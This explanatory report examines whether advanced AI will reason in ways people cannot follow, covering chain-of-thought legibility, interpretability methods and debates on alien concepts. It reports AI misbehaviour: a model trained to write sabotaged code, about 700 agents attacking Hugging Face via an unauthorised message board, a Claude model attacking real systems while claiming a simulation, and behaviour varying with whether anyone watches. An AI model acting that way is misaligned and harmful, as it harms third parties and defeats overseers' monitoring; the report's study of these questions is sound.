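# Whether advanced AI will reason in ways humans cannot follow, and what that means for human-AI collaboration

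## What it would mean for AI reasoning to diverge from human thought

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's reasoning diverges from human thought when it uses different concepts, methods or language to reason than people would. This can happen with large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write text of their own, such as answers to questions, computer code, plans and mathematical proofs. Nobody specifies in advance how a model should get from a question to an answer. It learns its methods during training, and they may or may not resemble a person's.

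Researchers disagree about how far AI reasoning will diverge from human thought as systems become more capable, and they often mix up three separate questions: whether AI systems will reason differently from people, whether people could learn to follow that reasoning, and whether people who couldn't follow it could still use or check the results. People can sometimes learn an unfamiliar method, as when someone who grew up with one way of doing long division learns another. They can also benefit from things they don't understand, as most people do when they take medicines whose action they couldn't explain.

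### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, which is made of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), when the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. No programmer chooses what the layers detect. In a network for images, the first layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

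The activations, the numbers that flow through the units while the network handles a particular input, change from one question to the next, while the weights stay the same. Text goes in at the first layer, the activations pass through the rest, and the network produces one more word or piece of a word. The program adds that to the text and runs the whole network again to get the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that every word takes billions of computations and that the company did not understand how its models do most of what they do.

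Researchers call a pattern of activations a representation when it tracks some feature of the input and affects what the network does next. For example, in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model completed it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a pattern linked to that word became active partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered "6".

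A concept is a unit of knowledge that groups cases together and helps whoever has it solve problems. The same researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. Using one pattern for four different tasks is a fair part of having a concept of a country. However, the technique finds patterns through their links to words in the model's vocabulary, so it is poorly suited to finding a concept that no word fits.

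The model does all of this without writing anything out. The explainer *What is neuralese?* likens the result of a single pass through the network to a snap answer, which works poorly for complicated mathematics or programming. Models do better when they first write out some working, called a chain of thought, which the program repeatedly feeds back into the network along with the question until the model reaches an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once said "a sugar cube". A model with a chain of thought considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against each line, and chose the coffee bean. Anyone can read the chain of thought, but it is not a transcript of the activations, and much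 of what the layers compute never appears in it.

How the working comes to look the way it does depends on training. In the first and longest stage a model learns to predict text, most of it by people, and this gives it human turns of phrase and probably some human habits of reasoning. Reinforcement learning comes later and makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The Chinese company DeepSeek set out one version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them. The training then compared each score with the rest of its group:

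advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the whole text of the right answers, including the working, more likely in future.

DeepSeek scored R1-Zero on whether its final answer was correct and whether its working sat between the required markers, but not on whether a person could follow the working. The researchers left this out on purpose because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's accuracy on a set of American mathematics competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its working became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, R1, the researchers added a reward for the share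 of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. Even a small loss gives a developer who cares only about scores a reason to leave readability out.

### Five things "alien" reasoning can mean

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, describes AI as "grown more than designed" and not directly comparable with human intelligence. In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues interpret this mainly as a point about AI's origin and abilities, which they distinguish from other meanings of "alien". They are right to do so, because something can have superior ability without being strange, as a pocket calculator does in arithmetic. At least five other meanings of "alien" do concern reasoning.

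The mildest form of divergence is an unexpected choice. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that surprised the professionals commenting on the game. But the move was legal, and players could discuss it like any other.

An AI system may also produce ideas that people would be unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) search for research proposals that fit what a field knows but that no existing group of researchers is well placed to make. They note that such ideas may look obvious in hindsight.

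An AI may also do a familiar task by an unfamiliar method. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. A model's own account of its method is therefore weak evidence about the method it used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own.

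Reasoning can also be in a language that people cannot read. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is a mild case, since a bilingual reader could read it. A more extreme case is neuralese, in which a network's internal numbers take the place of words. *Translating Neuralese*, by Andreas, Dragan and Klein, gives the example of a small grid of numbers that translates as "all clear", a very ordinary message in a strange code.

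The strangest divergence would be a concept with no human equivalent, which Pierucci and colleagues call a xeno-representation and this report calls an untranslatable concept. They argue formally that such concepts are possible, but acknowledge that whether trained models contain any is an empirical question. They give the hypothetical example of a pattern that researchers can locate, measure and switch on and off, with predictable effects on what the model does, although nobody can state what the pattern stands for. A concept is not untranslatable just because a language lacks a word for it. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can learn the difference in a minute.

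These meanings are easy to confuse. The addition example, which often strikes people as eerie, shows a model using a method nobody taught it. It is not evidence of untranslatable concepts, because people understand both estimating a sum and working out its last digit. Similarly, a readable chain of thought does not show that the underlying computation follows a human method.

### Three strengths of "cannot follow"

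The claim that people cannot follow a piece of reasoning can mean that they lack the time, that they would need years of training first, or that no amount of time and training would help.

Philosophers have a term from the study of computer simulations for processes that people lack the time to follow. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of the process that matters to the justification of its result. The same process can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to a colleague, or opaque today and clear next month. Simulations run so many steps so quickly that, in practice, no person or group can go through them all. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) applies the idea to language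 models and emphasises time. In this version, the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. For a sense of the scale, Anthropic's researchers in 2025 needed a few hours to understand what their method recovered of Claude's computation on a prompt of some tens of words, and the method recovered only a fraction of that computation.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what the relevant elements are. A scientist can know every step of a simulation if it is divided into a few big ones, but if the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits language models better. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads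 them can have a computer list every multiplication behind an answer but still have no idea why the model gave that answer and not another.

Reasoning that takes long training to follow is a more familiar obstacle. Almost no one but specialists can follow a proof in advanced mathematics, and everyone else relies on them. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schliesser's essay, thought that much of the opacity in relying on language models is of this kind, and Schliesser agreed. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, disagreed, arguing that a ruler can send an auditor to find out afterwards why officials acted as they did, but that no auditor we know of could work out how a language model produced its output. That goes too far, since the spider experiment is a small audit of this sort. Battistoli does identify a real difference, though. Newcomers to mathematics can learn from teachers and textbooks,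 but no comparable explanation exists for most of what happens inside a language model.

The remaining possibility is reasoning that people could not follow even in principle. Humphreys uses the term "essential" epistemic opacity for cases where a person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. But he applies it to simulations, where each step is ordinary arithmetic and there are simply too many steps for a person to follow. Scientists have worked with that kind of opacity since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. An idea that could never be taught to people would be much more serious, and of the five kinds of divergence, only an untranslatable concept would clearly lead to it.

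A reader can fail to follow written reasoning for reasons other than difficulty. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three cases. The chain of thought may leave out information a reader would need to predict the model's behaviour, it may include that information but be hard to understand, or it may be clear and the reader may still draw the wrong conclusion. Only the second case is a lack of legibility, which is how easily a competent person can read a piece of reasoning and see why each step is there. A clearly written chain of thought that omits the decisive step may be less useful than a garbled one that includes it.

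### Strange reasoning and bad goals

Divergence in reasoning is separate from divergence in goals. Anthropic's researchers examined a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to write subtly sabotaged code. At the start of its responses to ordinary coding requests, the active patterns included those for "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". The model's purpose was bad, but people can easily understand all of these concepts. Claude, by contrast, uses an odd method to add 36 and 59, but it is doing exactly what the user wanted.

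Reasoning that people cannot follow makes a system's bad goals harder to catch, though it does not make the goals themselves worse. Reading a system's reasoning is one of the main ways people find out what it is trying to do, and Pachocki describes this as OpenAI's primary bet for checking how its models behave in new situations. If training rewards only the outcome and leaves the chain of thought alone, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. He also reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is shrinking, partly because models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning down.

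### What counts as collaboration

Collaboration here means joint work to which both sides contribute. It differs from full delegation, where a person hands over a task and takes back the result, and from mere supervision, where a person watches and can stop the work but adds nothing to it. Humphreys makes a related distinction between "hybrid" science, which people and machines carry out together, and fully automated science. Only hybrid science needs methods that suit people as well as machines.

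Real workplaces mix these arrangements. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's account of its own research, in which people still contribute by setting priorities and judging which ideas to pursue. They also decide whether to pause or deploy a system, which is closer to supervision. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because much of that help is now delegated to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little oversight). More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

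How much of an AI's reasoning a person needs to follow depends on how they work with it. Someone who delegates a task needs only a way to check the result. A supervisor has to recognise problems as they happen. A collaborator needs to follow more than either, because they must understand the AI's unfinished work well enough to build on it or argue with it. Collaborators therefore have the most to lose if AI reasoning becomes impossible to follow.

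Opinion is divided on whether AI reasoning will diverge beyond what people can follow. One view is that it will, because training that rewards results will push the most capable systems beyond human concepts and language. Another is that people will still be able to follow it, because models organise what they know in recognisable ways; Anthropic calls Claude's internals "reminiscent of our own minds". A third view is that the outcome depends on how developers train their systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity", and *Monitorability Is Trainable* presents evidence that developers can preserve it if they train for it directly.

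## The case that advanced AI will think in ways people cannot follow

### An intelligence that nobody designed

Pachocki calls AI an alien mind largely because of how developers make it. They train it by repeating a simple optimisation step, a small adjustment of its weights, using a vast amount of computing power. The resulting system, in his words, "works through abstract concepts and can simulate facets of human behavior". Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but in both cases the overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". OpenAI regards its large training runs as experiments. The results sometimes surprise its researchers, and they become harder to interpret as the models become more capable.

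Other companies' leaders have made similar admissions. Urbain, in *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025), quotes Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The comparison with neuroscience slightly overstates the problem, because neuroscientists cannot record every neuron in a human brain. Crovella of Boston University told reporters, in an article carried by China Daily in 2025, that researchers can already measure every artificial neuron in a model, but they cannot yet explain what the measurements mean.

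Pachocki's remark that machine and human intelligence are not directly comparable reflects how uneven a model's abilities are. Current training improves easily scored skills faster than those that are hard to measure, so a model can be far ahead of people in one area and behind them in another. Once it surpasses people in enough areas, it becomes very useful or very dangerous, even if it is weak in others. This unevenness makes a model's overall ability hard to judge, but it has little bearing on whether people could follow its reasoning.

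Generalisation is how a system applies what it has learned to new cases. Pachocki argues that because machine intelligence comes from "a fundamentally different process", nobody can assume that it generalises from human principles the way a person would. As systems become smarter, they also work with higher-level concepts and in situations less like their training. No one has a satisfactory theory of how they will generalise, and Pachocki doubts that researchers will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

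This is a good reason not to assume similarity, but different processes can produce similar results. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, and both ended up with a lens that focuses light onto a retina. Researchers can measure whether networks and brains have converged in the same way. To show that AI reasoning will move away from human reasoning, Pachocki would need to identify something that pushes it in that direction.

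### AI that builds AI and talks to AI

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, describe two pressures that make AI harder to understand in *A narrowing window to understand AI*, published in *Science* in June 2026. One comes from AI systems that design and improve other AI systems. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* quotes their warning about "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". Horvitz and West call the result operational opacity, meaning that people can still see how well a system performs but find it increasingly hard to explain how it works.

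Engineers usually have a reason for choosing a design, and colleagues can ask what it was. If an AI agent tries thousands of designs and keeps whichever scores best, the score may be the only recorded reason for the choice. Horvitz and West suggest that systems which contribute to their own development should also produce explanations for people to examine. These would help only if they were accurate. When Claude explained how it had added numbers, it gave a clear and plausible description of carrying the 1, as children do, but it had used a different method.

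The other pressure comes from agents that communicate mainly with one another. Horvitz and West expect these agents' messages to drift away from familiar language and patterns of reasoning, making their behaviour hard for outsiders to interpret even though it stays coherent to the agents. They call this interactional opacity.

Research that Pierucci and colleagues review offers some experimental support for the view that advanced AI will think in ways people cannot follow. Kottur and colleagues found that agents trained to cooperate can reach near-perfect performance with codes that people can barely interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela started with agents that already communicated in human language and then rewarded them only for success at a task. The agents' language drifted away from ordinary usage unless the researchers added constraints to prevent it. This happens because a message earns a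 reward when it leads the receiver to act correctly, whether or not its words keep their usual meaning.

Training agents together can also change how they represent the world. Ohmer and colleagues found that when a code divided objects up by certain attributes, the agents came to represent those attributes more strongly, and partners' representations became more alike. Pierucci and colleagues speculate that with longer and larger training, populations of agents could develop shared concepts that are selected because they help with coordination, whether or not a person could understand them.

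The largest real cases suggest a more ordinary problem, which is that there can be too much material for people to read quickly. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' chains of thought. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the volume of material made it harder to work out what had happened. People could understand the agents' plans, but reading enough to do so took a great deal of time.

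Horvitz and West are mainly concerned with this kind of practical failure. They say that even partial understanding of a system is useful if it reveals a risk before the risk becomes hard to undo, and they do not think people need to understand every parameter. They also fear that people "will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Someone could accept all of this and still believe that a patient enough person could follow any piece of machine reasoning.

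### Exact explanations and understandable ones

Some writers think people could not follow advanced AI's reasoning even with enough time and interest. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the writer David Weinberger as saying that relying on machine learning is unlike a lay person's reliance on a string theorist, because a computer's justification "is not at all like human justification. It is alien." Yampolskiy then tries to prove that for some decisions by advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

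His main example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. An exact explanation would list all hundred facts and all the network's weights, which would be useless to the applicant. Giving only the two most important facts might be useful, but it would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

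Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits (000, 001 and so on) but only four strings of two, so no code can give every three-digit string its own two-digit abbreviation. Likewise, at any length, some strings cannot be shortened without losing information. Yampolskiy treats a decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a long string, and an explanation as a shorter string that loses nothing relevant. Some possible decisions therefore have no exact explanation simpler than the model itself. A system limited to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

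The mathematics is correct, but it concerns all possible strings, most of which are random. Networks can learn only because the world contains regularities, and those regularities make compression possible. The result does not indicate how many of a real system's decisions would resist explanation.

Complete accuracy is also a much higher standard than people normally apply. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that the network rejected her because her debts were four times her income, and that it would have approved her at three times. This explanation leaves out 98 of the facts, but it can still be true, and it is good enough for many purposes. The lender can check it by changing one number and running the network again.

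A further difficulty is that people can often manage with a proof that a decision was right, even without an account of how the system reached it. In one of Yampolskiy's own examples, a chess program might explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. The explanation is exact and a strong player can follow it, although it leaves out how the program found the move. The mortgage example, by contrast, concerns how the system reached its decision. Yampolskiy replies that proofs can themselves become too long or complex for anyone to follow, which is true of some proofs but not others.

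Yampolskiy's remaining arguments are weaker. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach because nobody has ever scored that high, but IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure how difficult a concept is. He also points out that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine could hold a trillion. But people have worked around that limit for thousands of years by writing things down, and he accepts that with unlimited time the difference would disappear in theory. Finally, he compares decisions to mathematical statements and cites Gödel's proof that some true statements have no proof, but if a statement has no proof, a machine cannot prove it either.

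Yampolskiy also acknowledges that people are black boxes. In experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated often made up reasons for what they had just done, and hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a face. He takes this as evidence that the limit applies to every sufficiently complex intelligence. If so, people already work with human colleagues who fail his standard.

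Colleagues who cannot say how they reached a judgement still share most of their concepts with other people. A doctor may be unable to explain why a patient looks unwell, but other doctors know what "unwell" means. An AI that reasoned with concepts people lack would be harder to follow, and Pierucci and colleagues examine this possibility.

### Counting the distinctions a model could make

Pierucci and colleagues begin with M, the set of all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. Within M is a smaller set, H, which contains the distinctions that people can adequately relate to human concepts, such as location, sentiment or truthfulness. Whatever is left over they call X:

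X = M \ H

The backslash means "without", so X contains the concepts in M that are not in H, which are the untranslatable ones. The scheme leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. Defining X does not show that it contains anything, so the researchers then compare the number of distinctions a network could make with the number that people could describe.

The state of a network at a given point is the full set of its activations there. A property is any collection of states, such as all those in which a pattern linked to refusing requests is stronger than some threshold. A description is a finite string of symbols, such as English text, mathematical notation or computer code. Descriptions can be any length, but all of them can be put in a single list, shortest first and then alphabetically. Mathematicians call a collection that can be listed this way countable.

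If there are infinitely many states, no such list can cover every property. The mathematician Georg Cantor found a way to prove this, which is to pair each description on the list with a different state and define a new property that includes each of these states exactly when its paired description leaves it out. Every description on the list is then wrong about at least one state, so none of them describes the new property. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

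Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only finitely many states. If it has N states, it has 2^N properties, because a property can include or exclude each state. Every property has a description, if only a complete list of the states it includes. But for a large network, that list may be far too long for anyone to write down, let alone understand. For real networks, the gap is therefore between all the properties that exist and those with a description short enough to use.

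This argument proves little, because it applies equally to a row of ten light switches. Each switch is on or off, so the row has 1,024 possible states and 2^1024 properties, a number with 309 digits. Any of these properties can be described by marking each state as in or out. For nearly all of them, no description is much shorter than that. Fewer than one in a thousand can be described in binary with at least eleven fewer digits than the full list of 1,024 marks. By this measure the row has an immense number of properties that match no human concept, yet nobody thinks that light switches have alien thoughts. The argument also applies to human brains, which have vastly more possible states than ten switches.

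Another problem with the infinite version is that the file storing a network's weights is a finite description of everything the network computes. The weights, plus instructions about where to look, are enough to specify any distinction the network uses, so a trained model cannot use a property that has no finite description. But it could use one whose only exact description is billions of numbers that a reader would learn nothing from.

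Pierucci and colleagues accept most of this. They say that the great majority of properties are arbitrary divisions, accidental correlations or noise, and so do not count as representations. They also expect models trained mostly on human writing to share many human categories. The counting argument shows that untranslatable concepts are possible, which few people would have doubted. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models use any.

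### Searching only for human concepts

Interpretability researchers have found many representations inside language models, and nearly all of them are familiar, such as places, emotions, deception and the refusal of requests. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this mostly reflects how researchers search, even though it seems to be good evidence that models think in human terms. They compare it to the question, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations in such a vast universe. Researchers may not have noticed alien concepts because they haven't looked in a way that could find them.

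Many standard methods must start from a human concept. To build a probe, researchers collect examples, label them by some property such as "true" or "false", and train a small program to predict the label from a model's activations. The probe can find only the property they labelled. Network Dissection compares the units of an image network with a fixed vocabulary of objects, parts, materials and colours. To find a "persona vector", researchers start with a written description of a character trait and compare the model's activations when it shows that trait and when it does not.

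Other methods start without labels. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at any one time. Researchers still commonly judge the results by whether a person can give the patterns sensible names, so patterns that people can't name tend to look like failures of the method. A sensible name can also be misleading. In experiments with simple artificial languages, Menon and colleagues found that patterns matching an understandable feature of the input sometimes had little effect on what the network computed.

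This is the best argument in the paper, and it weakens a common reason for confidence. Someone who searches a beach with a metal detector and finds only metal has learned very little about what else is in the sand. But the argument does not show that there is anything else to find. Models trained on human writing may mainly use human concepts, which would also explain why the concepts found in them are familiar. At present, the evidence fits both explanations about equally well.

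Neural networks have found structure in areas where people have few words, such as smell. The Principal Odor Map, a network's arrangement of smells based on the molecules that cause them, places smells that seem alike to people close together. It also predicts how the receptors, brains and behaviour of distantly related animal species respond. People can smell the differences but have few words for the map's dimensions, so their difficulty in following it may be partly one of language. An electronic nose, which records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, may pick up differences that no person can perceive.

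Pierucci and colleagues say that novelty alone does not make a concept hard for people to follow. A mermaid is an imaginary combination of familiar things, and everyone can understand it. As a better example of a concept people might not follow, they imagine a pattern in a model that is active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to reach its final chord but goes somewhere else, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person would probably say that these all involve a broken expectation, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact, which "broken expectation" captures only roughly.

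### A test for concepts nobody can name

Pierucci and colleagues propose reversing the usual order of work to find out whether such patterns exist. Researchers would first locate a pattern that recurs across many prompts and datasets, without deciding in advance what it means. They would then strengthen the pattern or replace it with a suitable baseline, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They would try to name the pattern only after that.

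The intervention needs careful controls, because pushing a network's activations in almost any direction will change its output somehow. Researchers would compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size and check that the model was not simply becoming less fluent. They would also look for candidates in one set of data and test them on another, since anyone who examines thousands of patterns will find some that seem striking by chance. The strength of the evidence can then be expressed as a ratio, which statisticians call a Bayes factor:

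Bayes factor = probability of the results if the pattern has its own effect ÷ probability of the results if it has none

A Bayes factor of 20 would mean that the results were 20 times as probable if the pattern had a specific effect as they would be if any similar disturbance had the same effect. It would not show whether the pattern has a human meaning. To test that, researchers would try to name the pattern using several methods. The pattern becomes a candidate for an untranslatable concept if the names are poor or keep changing while its effects stay the same.

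Researchers already locate patterns and intervene on them, but when they can't name a pattern, it is hard to know what that failure means. One of the paper's invented examples is a pattern that makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". It would seem meaningless until someone thought to check the letters, and then anyone could describe it in a sentence. The failure might also come from the tools, which can split a familiar concept into fragments or merge several into one. Menon and colleagues found that what a sparse autoencoder recovers depends heavily on how researchers set up its training.

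No number of failed attempts to understand a concept would prove that people can never understand it, and Pierucci and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They hope researchers could move from locating a pattern to measuring it, mapping its relations to other patterns, partly translating it and perhaps eventually understanding it. But if skilled teams kept finding patterns with strong and specific effects, and still had no good names for them after years of work, the case for untranslatable concepts would be much stronger than it is now. The paper offers only hypothetical examples and a plan for finding real ones.

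### Goals that depend on unfamiliar concepts

Untranslatable concepts would matter most if a system's goals depended on them. Goals are separate from reasoning, but they are made out of concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It can have this goal only if its model of the world includes paperclips. If its concept covers slightly different objects from ours, it will pursue a slightly different goal, even though people use the word "paperclip" for both. The goal could also shift later if the machine revised its model of the world and the old concept no longer fitted.

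Pierucci and colleagues see a related gap in safety testing. Developers test models for dangers they can already describe, such as deception, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. But a model's behaviour might depend on a combination of conditions that fits none of these categories, such as whether anyone is watching, which tools are available and how much of the task remains. Testers would notice if this combination led to behaviour they recognised as harmful, but they might misjudge when that behaviour would happen again.

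Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an incident that Anthropic investigated in 2026. Instructions for several cybersecurity tests said that Claude was working in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up let it reach real companies' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence to the contrary, and making the truth clearer did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic concluded that nobody should infer what Claude "believed" solely from its chain of thought. Pierucci and colleagues say the incident is not evidence of an untranslatable concept. A simpler possible explanation is that the model reasoned its way towards a conclusion that let it carry on with the task, as Anthropic thought another model in the same investigation had done.

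Even so, the investigators could read everything Claude wrote but could not be sure what had guided its actions. Pierucci and colleagues want developers to be able to detect and restrain a harmful pattern by its effects, before anyone can say what it means. Scientists have often measured and controlled things they could not yet explain.

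## The case that people will still be able to understand machine thought

### Concepts that fit the world

A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting what a gearbox will do takes only one number for each gear, its angle of rotation. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), thinks most of the physical world is like this. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, consists of three claims: for most systems, a short summary holds all the information that is relevant to things far away from the system; these summaries are the concepts people use every day, such as trees and cars; and many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. If all three claims are true, a very capable AI would mostly think with concepts that people already have or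 could learn.

The simplest example is a box of gas. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds grows, so an observer who starts with even a tiny error soon loses track of the individual molecules. After that, the only things worth knowing are the ones collisions can't change: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth argues that this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas and not on the observer.

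Human history offers some evidence for the hypothesis. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that groups on different continents, with no shared schooling, formed concepts that the others could recognise. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, add that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already narrowed down what it might mean. But all of these learners are people, with similar brains and bodies, so we can't tell from this evidence how much their concepts depend on the world and how much on the human mind. Human concepts also change over time. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth.

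### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell have proved a theorem about when one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated parts of a box of gas. Each of them explains the connection between the two parts with a hidden variable, which plays the role of a concept. Alice's concept, Λ, is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

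mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, studying one part of the gas tells her nothing more about the other. Redundancy means she can work out Λ from either part alone. Temperature very nearly meets both conditions.

If Alice's concept is natural, any concept Bob uses that also meets the mediation condition contains enough information to work hers out. Bob's concept must capture all the information the two parts of the gas share, and that includes Alice's concept. Only natural concepts come with this guarantee, because Bob could use a complete description of either X₁ or X₂ as his concept, so Alice's must be recoverable from each alone. The theorem also holds approximately for concepts that nearly meet the conditions.

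The theorem offers only limited reassurance about advanced AI. It covers only observations about which Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and people want advanced AI largely for predictions they can't make themselves. Some sets of observations have no natural concept at all. If a human concept is natural, an AI's concepts contain enough information to recover it, which helps researchers looking for human concepts inside a model. But for people to follow the AI, the AI's own concepts would have to be natural. Even then, people may be unable to find the translation, just as someone without the key can't read a long message in a good modern cipher, even though it usually has only one sensible reading.

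### Different goals, different concepts

The main objection to the hypothesis is that minds share concepts because the minds are alike. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with two systems that see a six-by-six grid in the same way and can turn its squares black or white. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. If both have limited memory, the first will probably develop concepts for the two halves, and the second for the rim and the middle, because their goals differ. The essay argues that if the hypothesis covers only systems with similar senses, limits and goals, it is close to the claim that identical systems think alike.

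A commenter who defends the hypothesis replies that a narrow system may need only a few of the natural concepts, but a very capable, general-purpose one will need nearly all of them. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human technology advanced. The commenter adds that the hypothesis would be undermined if capable, general-purpose systems in the same environment ended up with different concepts because they had different goals or constraints. It would also be undermined if minds drew on a continuous range of slightly different concepts, because the hypothesis predicts a limited number of distinct ones.

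These are fair tests as long as researchers decide in advance which systems count as capable and general. Otherwise a defender of this view could dismiss any strange concept as a sign that the system was not yet capable enough.

*Abstractions are not Natural* also discusses honeybees, which dance to tell one another where to find flowers. People learned to read the dance only through years of deliberate study, which the essay treats as evidence against natural convergence. The example is more encouraging about whether people could come to understand an AI, because they worked out a code used by an animal very unlike themselves, without the bees' help.

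The hypothesis is more plausible for physical things than for concepts about minds. A commenter on *The Plan* argues that love and humour may be natural concepts for people but not for AI systems, because they depend on how human minds work. By the same reasoning, an AI might have concepts for its own workings that people have never needed. Wentworth acknowledges that his theory does not yet explain how a mind would represent natural concepts or what laws connect them. An AI could therefore share people's concepts and still use them in unfamiliar ways, as Claude does when it adds two numbers.

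### Could anyone recognise a wholly alien language?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of wholly untranslatable thought makes no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he criticised the view that different cultures or periods of science can have concepts so different that no one can translate between them. He noticed that people who hold this view still translate the concepts they call untranslatable. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, claimed that Hopi contained a metaphysics too alien to match up with English, but used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

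Davidson's argument depends on how people interpret one another. Suppose you and a friend see a ketch, a two-masted boat, and your friend calls it a yawl, a similar boat with the rear mast further back. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. You can reach that conclusion only by assuming that your friend is right about most of what you can both see.

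The problem is harder with a complete stranger, because you can't work out what their words mean without knowing what they believe, or the reverse. Davidson thinks the only way to start is to assume that the stranger is right about most things and see which sentences they accept in which circumstances. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson thinks it is necessary rather than generous, because nobody could identify a mistake or a disagreement without a large background of agreement.

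Davidson questions the claim that a system could have a full set of concepts, none of which people can translate, by asking what would show that these are concepts. One suggestion is that they organise the world. But organising something, such as a closet, means arranging the things in it. To see that a language organises the world, people would have to pick out the things it organises, and they would then have begun to translate it. Another suggestion is that the system's beliefs fit the evidence. Davidson says this amounts to calling them mostly true, and he doubts that anyone can understand what it is for a sentence to be true in a language without the idea of translating it.

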